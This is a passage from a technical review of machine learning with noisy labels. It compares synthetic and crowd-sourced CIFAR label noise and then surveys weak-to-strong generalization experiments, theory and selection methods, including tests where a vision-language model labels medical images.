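The upper bound assumes that the rules the student can learn include the one the labeler follows, including its mistakes. If the student's features ignore lighting, the student can't treat dark photographs differently. Of the dogs in the training data, 60 percent are labeled "dog" and 40 percent "cat", the same proportions as with the random labeler, and with enough data the student learns to recognize dogs in any light. The best features for this purpose separate cats from dogs but don't separate the labeler's mistakes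 from its correct answers.

A more flexible student can therefore do worse, and Zhu and colleagues have an experiment that fits this. They used a small version of DINOv2, the image network pretrained without labels, and a set of human labels for CIFAR-10 in which 40 percent are wrong. A linear classifier on the fixed features reached 91.1 percent accuracy. When they went on to train the whole network on the same labels, accuracy fell to 67.4 percent. With clean labels, training the whole network had raised accuracy from 96.1 to 98.2 percent. (Some of the damage must come from memorizing individual labels, which would happen with random errors too.)

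### Synthetic instance-dependent noise

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* describes three ways experimenters make label errors depend on the image. One flips labels more often near the boundary between classes, another gives different groups of images different noise rates, and a third, called part-dependent noise, builds each image's transition matrix from the parts of the image.

Xiaobo Xia and colleagues introduced part-dependent noise in 2020. Their standard program draws each image's flip rate at random from a bell curve around the target rate, then multiplies the pixels by a random matrix to set how likely each wrong label is. The pixels therefore influence which wrong label a dog gets, but a blurred photo of a dog is no more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one.

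Part-dependent noise is much harder than symmetric noise at the same rate. Zhu and colleagues trained noise-ignorant linear classifiers under both. They used DINOv2 features for the exclusive symmetric noise, and the scores imply that they used the same features for the part-dependent noise.

| Noise rate on CIFAR-10 | Symmetric, exclusive | Part-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| 20% | 99.2 | 98.9 |
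| 30% | 99.1 | 98.2 |
| 40% | 99.1 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 99.1 | 74.7 |
| 80% | 95.5 | – |
| 90% | 10.1 | – |

At 50 percent symmetric noise, the true class leads by 44 percentage points. Part-dependent noise can send most of an image's errors to a single wrong class, and then a 50 percent noise rate leaves the true class with hardly any lead. The experiment in the last row also confirms that 90 percent exclusive noise on CIFAR-10 leaves nothing to learn.

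This explains why most tests with structured errors stop at 40 or 50 percent. At 40 percent class-conditional noise, Li and colleagues got 93.4 percent accuracy from DivideMix at its best epoch and 92.1 at the end, while ordinary training ended at 72.3. The 50 percent limit they gave for class-conditional noise also applies to a single image if all its errors go to one wrong class. A yes-or-no task has only one wrong class, so any image with a flip rate above 50 percent misleads the student.

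Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, tested instance-dependent noise at 60 percent. One of their loss functions reached 76.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 54.7 percent on CIFAR-100, while ordinary training reached 37.2 and 24.7 percent. Results this good are possible only if the errors for most images are spread over several classes, so that the true class can be the most common label at 40 percent.

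Papers generate "40 percent instance-dependent noise" in different ways, and its difficulty varies. The experiments in *Drainage* and those of Hu and Ma both used an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 and shared several loss functions. Under 40 percent class-conditional noise, one of these, active negative loss, scored 78.1 percent in *Drainage* and 77.9 percent in Hu and Ma. Under 40 percent instance-dependent noise, it scored 76.5 and 86.1 percent. Two other shared loss functions also had close scores on class-conditional noise and a gap of about 9 points on instance-dependent noise. The training recipes are evidently comparable, so the instance-dependent noise must have differed greatly in difficulty. *Drainage* uses the part-dependent method to generate it, while Hu and Ma describe their method as a class-conditional label generator.

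### Human labels for CIFAR

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* replaced synthetic noise with real mistakes. Its authors paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the CIFAR training images. For CIFAR-10, three different workers labeled each image, at a base rate of three cents for every ten images. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has several versions:

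| Label set | How it chooses the label | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N Aggregate | Majority vote of three workers | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10N Random 1, 2 and 3 | One worker's label | 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10N Worst | A wrong label, if any worker gave one | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100N | One worker's label | 40.2% |

The high error rate of the Worst set is partly artificial, because building it required the clean labels. No group of workers mislabeled 40 percent of CIFAR-10 images in a single pass.

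The workers' mistakes were also closer to those of the random labeler than to those of the consistent one. A vote among three workers halved the error rate. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been wrong on at most 8.3 percent of the images. It was wrong on 9.0 percent, so the errors clustered only slightly on the same images. All three workers gave the same label to 60.27 percent of the images, and all three were right on 59.79 percent. They agreed on a wrong label for only about 0.5 percent, or about 240 of the 50,000 images.

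To estimate the signal strength for the Worst set, Zhu and colleagues trained one linear classifier on clean labels and another on the noisy ones, both with DINOv2 features, and compared the predicted probabilities. They estimated that at most 4 percent of the images have no signal, although 40 percent of the labels are wrong. The consistent labeler has the same error rate but no signal on 40 percent of its images. The estimate depends on the features, since a linear classifier can't detect errors that follow a more complicated rule. But the classifier trained on noisy labels reached 95.7 percent accuracy, only 3.5 points below the one trained on clean labels, which supports the estimate.

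CIFAR-100N is harder. The workers who labeled it first chose one of 20 broad groups and then a class within it, and for 25 percent of the images even the group was wrong. Most wrong labels name one of a few similar classes. About a fifth of the snakes and worms, for example, have each other's label. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label is wrong, so a student that learns the most common label gets these classes wrong. The linear classifier on DINOv2 features scored 83.2 percent with these labels, almost 10 points below its score with clean labels.

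These are test accuracies for methods old and new:

| Method | Reported by | CIFAR-10N Random 1 | CIFAR-10N Worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Fan and Li | 83.8 | 67.7 | 47.8 |
| Co-teaching | Fan and Li | 87.8 | 62.3 | 40.5 |
| DivideMix | Fan and Li | 92.8 | 89.2 | 55.2 |
| DivideMix | Zhu and colleagues | 95.2 | 92.6 | 71.1 |
| ProMix (2023) | Zhu and colleagues | 97.4 | 96.3 | 73.8 |
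| ANNE (2025) with TRACE (2026) | Fan and Li | 96.2 | 93.5 | 66.6 |
| IDO (2025), large pretrained network | Zhang and colleagues | – | – | 81.4 |
| Linear classifier, SimCLR features | Zhu and colleagues | 91.7 | 87.8 | 58.0 |
| Linear classifier, DINOv2 features | Zhu and colleagues | 98.8 | 95.7 | 83.2 |

Co-teaching does better than standard training when 17 percent of the labels are wrong and worse when 40 percent are. This would be expected if its selection step let consistent errors through, but the evidence is weak because results can depend more on how a group runs a method than on which method it uses. The two sets of scores for DivideMix on CIFAR-100N, for example, differ by 16 points.

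The linear classifier on DINOv2 features scores best in two of the three columns, though it does nothing to find or correct wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues chose its settings by cross-validation on the noisy labels, so it used no clean labels. The same method scores 25 points lower on CIFAR-100N with SimCLR features learned from the CIFAR images alone, so most of its success comes from the features, as it did under symmetric noise.

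### Do the rankings carry over?

If the best methods under symmetric noise were also the best under structured noise, the usual benchmarks would at least help in choosing a method. Zhang and colleagues provide a fairly controlled test, with the same pretrained 50-layer network and the same nominal 40 percent noise rate on CIFAR-100 throughout:

| Method | Symmetric | Instance-dependent | Class-conditional |
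|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.4 | 58.8 | 53.4 |
| Early-learning regularization | 78.2 | 79.7 | 75.6 |
| DivideMix | 83.1 | 81.3 | 66.6 |
| UNICON | 83.2 | 82.2 | 76.8 |
| DISC (2023) | 82.2 | 82.3 | 77.1 |
| IDO (2025) | 83.8 | 83.8 | 78.2 |

IDO always ranks first and standard training last, but the order of the methods in between changes. DivideMix is 5 points ahead of early-learning regularization under symmetric noise, less than 2 ahead under instance-dependent noise, and 9 behind under class-conditional noise. Li and colleagues had earlier found a similar reversal on CIFAR-10. M-correction, a predecessor of their method, beat a meta-learning method under 50 percent symmetric noise (92.0 to 89.3 percent) but lost to it under 40 percent class-conditional noise (87.4 to 89.2 percent).

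Results at high symmetric noise are an even poorer guide to performance under instance-dependent noise. Among the eight strongest existing methods in Fan and Li's comparison on CIFAR-100, the rank correlation between scores at 80 percent symmetric noise and at 40 percent instance-dependent noise is about 0.45, where 1 would mean an identical order. ANNE ranks first and DISC last at 80 percent symmetric noise, yet both tie for fourth under instance-dependent noise. With eight methods, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance.

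Rankings under synthetic instance-dependent noise don't reliably predict results on human labels. On CIFAR-10, the loss function in *Drainage* beat an older one, generalized cross-entropy, by 3.5 points under 40 percent part-dependent noise, but lost to it by almost 2 points on the Worst set of human labels. Accuracy also differs between the two kinds of noise. Fan and Li list DivideMix at 76.1 percent on CIFAR-100 with 40 percent synthetic instance-dependent noise, and at 55.2 percent on the human labels of CIFAR-100N, where the same share is wrong. IDO drops from 83.8 percent with the synthetic noise to 73.6 percent with the human labels. But Zhu and colleagues' linear classifier did better on human labels for CIFAR-10, with 95.7 percent accuracy on the Worst set against 93.4 percent under part-dependent noise.

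## When the labeler is a weaker model

The crowd workers who labeled CIFAR-10 rarely agreed on a wrong answer. A model tends to repeat a mistake on similar inputs, so its errors are more consistent. But the student, a larger pretrained model, has an advantage over a network trained from scratch on CIFAR, because it may already have learned most of what the task requires.

### Performance gap recovered

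Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, described the standard experiment, which they ran at OpenAI:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on half of a dataset, with true labels. This is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half, and fine-tune a larger pretrained model on those labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

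The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student gets from the supervisor's accuracy to the ceiling:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. In one of their image tests, the supervisor's accuracy was 56.6 percent, the student's was 64.2 and the ceiling was 74.9, so the PGR was 7.6/18.3, or about 0.42. Another student in the same test was less accurate, at 60.7 percent, but had a higher PGR, 0.58, because its ceiling was only 63.7.

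The main tests used 22 language datasets, which Burns and colleagues converted to yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in almost every case. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR was about 0.25. PGR was only about 0.1 on the data for ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two answers a person will prefer.

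### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues tested how much the type of error matters by building supervisors whose errors they could control. They used SciQ, a set of science questions with proposed answers that a model has to judge right or wrong. A mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family turned each question into a list of features, and the supervisors and students were linear classifiers on those features. Supervisors could use only the first few hundred or so, while students could use more. A student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly, mistakes included, by giving the extra features a weight of zero. The supervisors learned from 10,000 true labels and then labeled 13,000 other questions.

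Students trained on these labels were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they had learned its mistakes. Students trained instead on true labels that had been flipped at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's became much more accurate than their labels.

A third version mixed the two kinds of error. The researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features, and the student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy. If a supervisor is right 70 percent of the time, for example, randomly flipping a fifth of its labels leaves 62 percent of them right. A student with enough data can get back to about 70 percent, but it keeps the supervisor's own mistakes. How much a student like this can gain depends on how much of the error is random.

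Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned whole language models on six sets of labels with equal accuracy. One set came from a real weak supervisor. For the others, they started from the true labels and flipped one of these groups:

- random examples
- the longest examples
- the shortest examples
- the examples on which a strong model trained on true labels was least confident
- the examples on which that model was most confidently right

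PGR varied widely among the six. Students often kept improving throughout training with random flips, but with the real supervisor's labels they often improved at first and then began to learn its errors. They learned the errors much faster when the longest examples had the wrong labels, presumably because length is so easy to learn.

In the most extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by stating the supervisor's answer in every prompt and asking the student what it thought. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, a training method described below, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed a real gain.

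In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to human supervisors, because a very capable model trained on human text will probably be good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes.

### Overfitting without memorization

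A CIFAR network usually needs many passes through the data to memorize its wrong labels. In the reward-modeling test, students with much weaker supervisors got worse well before the end of the first epoch. They had seen no example twice, so they must have been learning the supervisor's systematic errors, which recur on new inputs, rather than memorizing individual labels.

Stopping at the best point raised PGR by about 0.05 in that test, but finding this point required true labels. On the language datasets, stopping at the best point raised PGR by 0.15 compared with training to the end, and by 0.10 compared with stopping based on held-out weak labels. Validating on noisy labels works when the errors are random, because they cancel out. A weak supervisor's validation labels contain the same mistakes as its training labels, so a student that copies the supervisor perfectly gets a perfect validation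 score.

### Noisy-label techniques on the language tasks

Burns and colleagues tried several techniques that resemble those from the image benchmarks. Most of these experiments were preliminary and not carefully tuned, so the failures are weaker evidence than the successes.

| Technique | Random errors on CIFAR-10 | Labels from a weaker language model |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting labels likely to be right | Self-paced selection raised accuracy from 48.9 to 71.1% at 50% exclusive noise | Helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not at 70 to 80% |
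| Noise-robust loss | Raised accuracy from 17.0 to 42.8% at 80% noise, probably exclusive | No improvement |
| Consistency across altered inputs | Robust LR reached 92.8% with strong alterations and 48.7% without them at 90% inclusive noise | No improvement from rephrasing the text |
| Stopping at the best epoch | Accuracy was 62.9% instead of 26.1% at 80% inclusive noise | Raised PGR by about 0.15 on the language datasets |
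| Training on the network's own predictions | DivideMix reached 93.2% at 80% inclusive noise, against 62.9% for ordinary training | Raised median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the largest gap |

The selection method kept the 5 to 20 percent of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. The supervisors' confidence was usually a good guide to their accuracy, so a supervisor that was right 60 percent of the time would be right more often on this subset. But the method discards at least 80 percent of the data, which is probably why it stopped helping with better supervisors. It also differs from small-loss selection, which uses the student's loss instead of the supervisor's confidence.

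The noise-robust loss was generalized cross-entropy, which gives less weight than ordinary cross-entropy to labels to which the student assigns very low probability. This helps only if the student assigns low probability to wrong labels, and it may not do so when the supervisor's errors are consistent.

### The confidence loss

The confidence loss was the most successful technique on the language datasets. It trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's answer and the student's own answer:

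$$L = \text{CE}\bigl(f(x),\; (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f_t(x)\bigr)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, $f(x)$ is the student's probability of "yes" for input $x$, and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. The pseudo-label $\hat f_t(x)$ is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. Over the first fifth of training, the weight $\alpha$ rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

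Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent and the student's own answer is "no". At $\alpha = 0.75$, the target for "yes" is 0.25 × 0.9, or 22.5 percent, so the student trains towards "no". Even if the supervisor were certain, the target for "yes" would be only 25 percent. For the largest students, $\alpha$ passes 0.5 after about 13 percent of training, and from then on the target always favors the student's current answer. In DivideMix, by contrast, label refinement can't change which class a trusted label favors.

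A method that relies on the student's predictions this early needs those predictions to be mostly right. That may be why the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students and helped most when the student was far stronger than the supervisor. In those cases it also reduced overfitting. Using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training raised PGR by about 0.15 under ordinary training, but only by about 0.05 with the confidence loss.

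Like DivideMix, the method assumes that the classes are balanced. It sets $t$ so that exactly half the examples in each batch count as "yes". This suited the experiment because Burns and colleagues had balanced the datasets by dropping examples from the larger class. The assumption made little difference for most datasets but a large difference for a few. With unbalanced classes, the experimenter would have to estimate the right proportion from the supervisor's predictions.

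### What the student already knew

A student can reach a high PGR without learning the task from the weak labels. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with only five correctly labeled examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning. Their pretraining data probably included similar questions, so the weak labels mainly had to indicate which task to do. Noisy CIFAR labels play a similar role when a network has already grouped the images and needs only a name for each group.

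Fine-tuning on weak labels can also make a student worse than it was before, as happened on chess puzzles to some students with very weak supervisors. But it can improve a model's features even when the model's answers remain poor. On some of the language datasets, a linear classifier trained with true labels on the original model's features scored 72 percent. The same kind of classifier scored 78 percent after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, while fine-tuning the model entirely on true labels gave 82 percent.

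The image experiment avoids the problem that the student may have already been trained on the answers. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled 40,000 ImageNet photographs. The students were linear classifiers on features from DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2 that also learned from images without labels.

| Student's features | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, 50-layer residual network | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 0.58 |
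| DINO, vision transformer | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 0.42 |

Both students beat AlexNet without training on any human labels, but the better one still finished more than 10 points below its ceiling. ImageNet also has a thousand classes, so AlexNet's labels were far more informative than those of a two-class supervisor with the same accuracy.

### Gain and disagreement

If a student can improve only by departing from its supervisor, the amount of disagreement might predict the gain. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, proved a version of this for classification. They measure disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as they differ. Up to an error term,

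$$\text{loss of student} \;\le\; \text{loss of supervisor} \;-\; \text{disagreement}.$$

The proof is geometric. The rules the student can express form a region that contains the true rule, and the supervisor's rule lies outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor's rule. If the region is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its rules, the student ends up closer to the true rule than the supervisor is, by at least the amount the two disagree.

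The result requires that the student can express the true rule but not the supervisor's. If it can express the supervisor's rule, the nearest point is the supervisor itself and the guaranteed gain is zero, which fits the SciQ result. Disagreement alone doesn't guarantee a gain, since a student could also disagree with its supervisor by answering at random.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with AlexNet as the supervisor and DINO features for the students. Each student averaged 100 linear classifiers, which makes the set of possible students closer to convex, and trained with a reversed form of the usual loss. On both datasets, the student that disagreed more with AlexNet had lower test loss and higher accuracy, but two students are limited evidence for a general relationship. The disagreement was also consistently larger than the gain, contrary to the inequality.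 One reason is that the students couldn't express the true rule exactly. The results matched the inequality better when the researchers measured loss against the best strong model instead of the true labels.

The theorem covers loss but doesn't guarantee any gain in accuracy. Suppose a supervisor always gives its answer a probability of 99 percent but is right only 70 percent of the time. Its average loss is 1.39. A student that gives the same answers with 70 percent confidence has a loss of 0.61. The gain and the disagreement are both 0.78, as in the theorem, but the student hasn't corrected any answers.

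Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student's improvement in loss over its supervisor can't exceed a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Ordinary training reduces that disagreement, so the more closely a student fits the weak labels, the less it can improve on them.

Disagreement between the supervisor and the student can be useful if they know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers a student that starts at 60 percent accuracy, learns from a supervisor with 70 percent, and ends at 75. It proposes that this happens through complementary knowledge, where the supervisor has learned some things from true labels that the student lacks, and the student already knows some things that the supervisor doesn't.

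### How a student can outgrow systematic errors

When a supervisor is no better than chance on some inputs, its labels for those inputs carry no signal, and in the worst case no student can do better on them. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a case in which the student can do better, because it learns what it needs from other inputs.

A weak supervisor might recognize dogs by their faces but not by their tails. It labels a photograph correctly if a face is visible and guesses if only a tail is. Photographs that show both are labeled correctly because of the face, and a student that can recognize tails learns from them that a tail also means "dog". The student can then classify photographs that show only a tail. Oh and colleagues proved that this works for a two-class task with artificial data, a linear supervisor and a small nonlinear network as the student.

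In Oh and colleagues' simulation, 40 percent of the inputs had only easy cues, 30 percent had only hard cues and 30 percent had both. The supervisor reached 85.1 percent accuracy, about what it would get by guessing on the hard-only inputs and getting the rest right. A student trained on 75 of its labels did about as well as the supervisor, and one trained on 2,000 did better. With 20,000 labels, the student became almost perfect early in training and then fell back towards the supervisor's accuracy. Oh and colleagues didn't prove that this decline must happen, but they attribute it to wrong labels coming to dominate the gradient, much as Liu and colleagues did for memorization on CIFAR.

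The gains were smaller on pairs of MNIST digits, some of which the researchers had made very faint. The student had to classify the digits as even or odd. With 1,000 weak labels it scored 88.3 percent against the supervisor's 85.9, but with 500 it scored 84.6 against 86.1. The students' standard deviations ranged from about 1 to 4 points, so the pattern is only suggestive.

The proof requires more inputs with both kinds of cue than inputs with only hard cues, so hard-only inputs must make up less than half of the total. Since the supervisor guesses on those and is almost always right on the others, its accuracy has to be above 75 percent. A supervisor of this kind with 55 percent accuracy would be guessing on 90 percent of the inputs, leaving too few for the student to learn the hard cues from. The theorem gives no reason to expect learning in that case, though it doesn't rule it out.

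Even correct labels on easy inputs may not be enough for a model to do well on hard ones. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with the right answers, the models got no better at hard puzzles. On the language datasets, however, large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

Other theories rely on what the student learned in pretraining, or on stopping early. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses a model in which the student learns an easy, specialized skill from the supervisor's imperfect labels and keeps a harder one from pretraining. Too much training on the labels can make it forget the harder skill. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies students that predict numbers instead of classes. A student that stops training early has copied the simpler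 components of the supervisor's predictions, which contain the target, but has barely begun to copy the more complex ones.

### Selection and relabeling since 2025

Several newer methods adapt selection and relabeling to labels from models. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses a method similar in outline to DivideMix. It keeps the questions that the weak model answers consistently and trains the strong model on those answers. The strong model then relabels the discarded questions, and a second filter removes its uncertain answers. Label accuracy rose steadily as the filter became stricter, but a filter based on consistency keeps the errors that a model makes consistently.

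*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) first predicts whether the strong model can answer a question. If so, the strong model trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on a smoothed version of the weak label. The predictor learns from questions with true answers, so the method uses clean labels as well as weak ones.

*Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small network to predict, from the weak model's internal representations, whether its label is correct. The student trains only on the labels predicted to be correct. Small-loss selection would miss a consistent error that the student fits easily, but this method could catch it if the supervisor's internal state is unusual when it makes the error. Across several domains, training on the selected labels often matched training on true labels, and sometimes did better. Part of the benefit came from selecting easier examples. Using the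 student as the supervisor for the next round could bring further gains each time.

Researchers have also applied co-teaching to labels made by models. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) starts from boxes that a vision-language model has drawn around objects in images. It selects individual objects instead of whole images because one image can contain both good and bad boxes.

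### A vision-language model against random flips

*From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) directly tests, on medical images, whether a model's errors do more harm than random flips at the same rate. The labeler, BiomedCLIP, is a vision-language model with about 400 million parameters, while the students had between 8 and 89 million. Because the labeler was larger than the students, this isn't a weak-to-strong experiment.

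The results below are AUCs. In a yes-or-no task, the AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. All students also had a few true labels.

| Task | True labels | Model-made or flipped labels | Error rate | AUC, BiomedCLIP labels | AUC, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in tissue samples, two classes | 10 | 50,000 | 27.2% | 0.844 | 0.946 |
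| Skin lesions, eight classes | 10 | 5,000 | 20.5% | 0.593 | 0.782 |
| Chest X-rays, 15 yes-or-no labels | 50 | 5,000 | 28.3% | 0.621 | 0.588 |

Random label flips did little harm on the tissue samples, but BiomedCLIP's errors kept students close to its own AUC of 0.84. Six student networks with at most 50 true labels each had a best score between 0.841 and 0.865, while a student trained on 100 true labels alone reached 0.868. Adding BiomedCLIP labels to a larger set of true labels made students worse, and adding more made them worse still. With 5,000 true labels, AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.954 with 1,000 added labels and to 0.874 with 50,000.

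Random flips did more harm on the chest X-rays because most findings there are rare. If 2 percent of patients have a condition, flipping 28.3 percent of the labels gives about 28 false positives for every 1.4 true ones. BiomedCLIP only judged whether an X-ray looked abnormal, but that still says something about most of the findings. (It was misleading for the label "No Finding", where students that relied on it had an AUC of 0.284, far worse than guessing.)

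Xu and colleagues also tried co-teaching on the skin images, with 5,000 BiomedCLIP labels. With 10, 20 or 50 true labels, it scored 0.02 to 0.04 lower than ordinary training. With 1,000 true labels, it scored 0.755. Ordinary training scored 0.624 in that test but 0.733 in what appears to be the same setting elsewhere in the paper, so the gain from co-teaching could be 0.131 or only 0.022. Training on true labels alone scored 0.854. Co-teaching seems to have helped only when there were enough true labels to make BiomedCLIP's mistakes stand out.

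Filtering by confidence gave mixed results. On the tissue samples, keeping about half of BiomedCLIP's labels raised their accuracy from 72.8 to 83.6 percent. Students with 10 or 20 true labels became very slightly worse, while those with 50 or more improved by 0.01 to 0.03.

In one test on skin images, the labeler, BiomedCLIP, was close to chance with some prompts. Its AUC ranged from 0.539 to 0.671 depending on how the prompt was worded. The researchers added 5,000 of its labels to 10 true ones and compared the student with one trained on the 10 true labels alone. With the two best prompts, where BiomedCLIP scored 0.615 and 0.671, the added labels raised the student's AUC by 0.043 and 0.098. With the two worst, at 0.539 and 0.543, they lowered it by 0.047 and 0.032.
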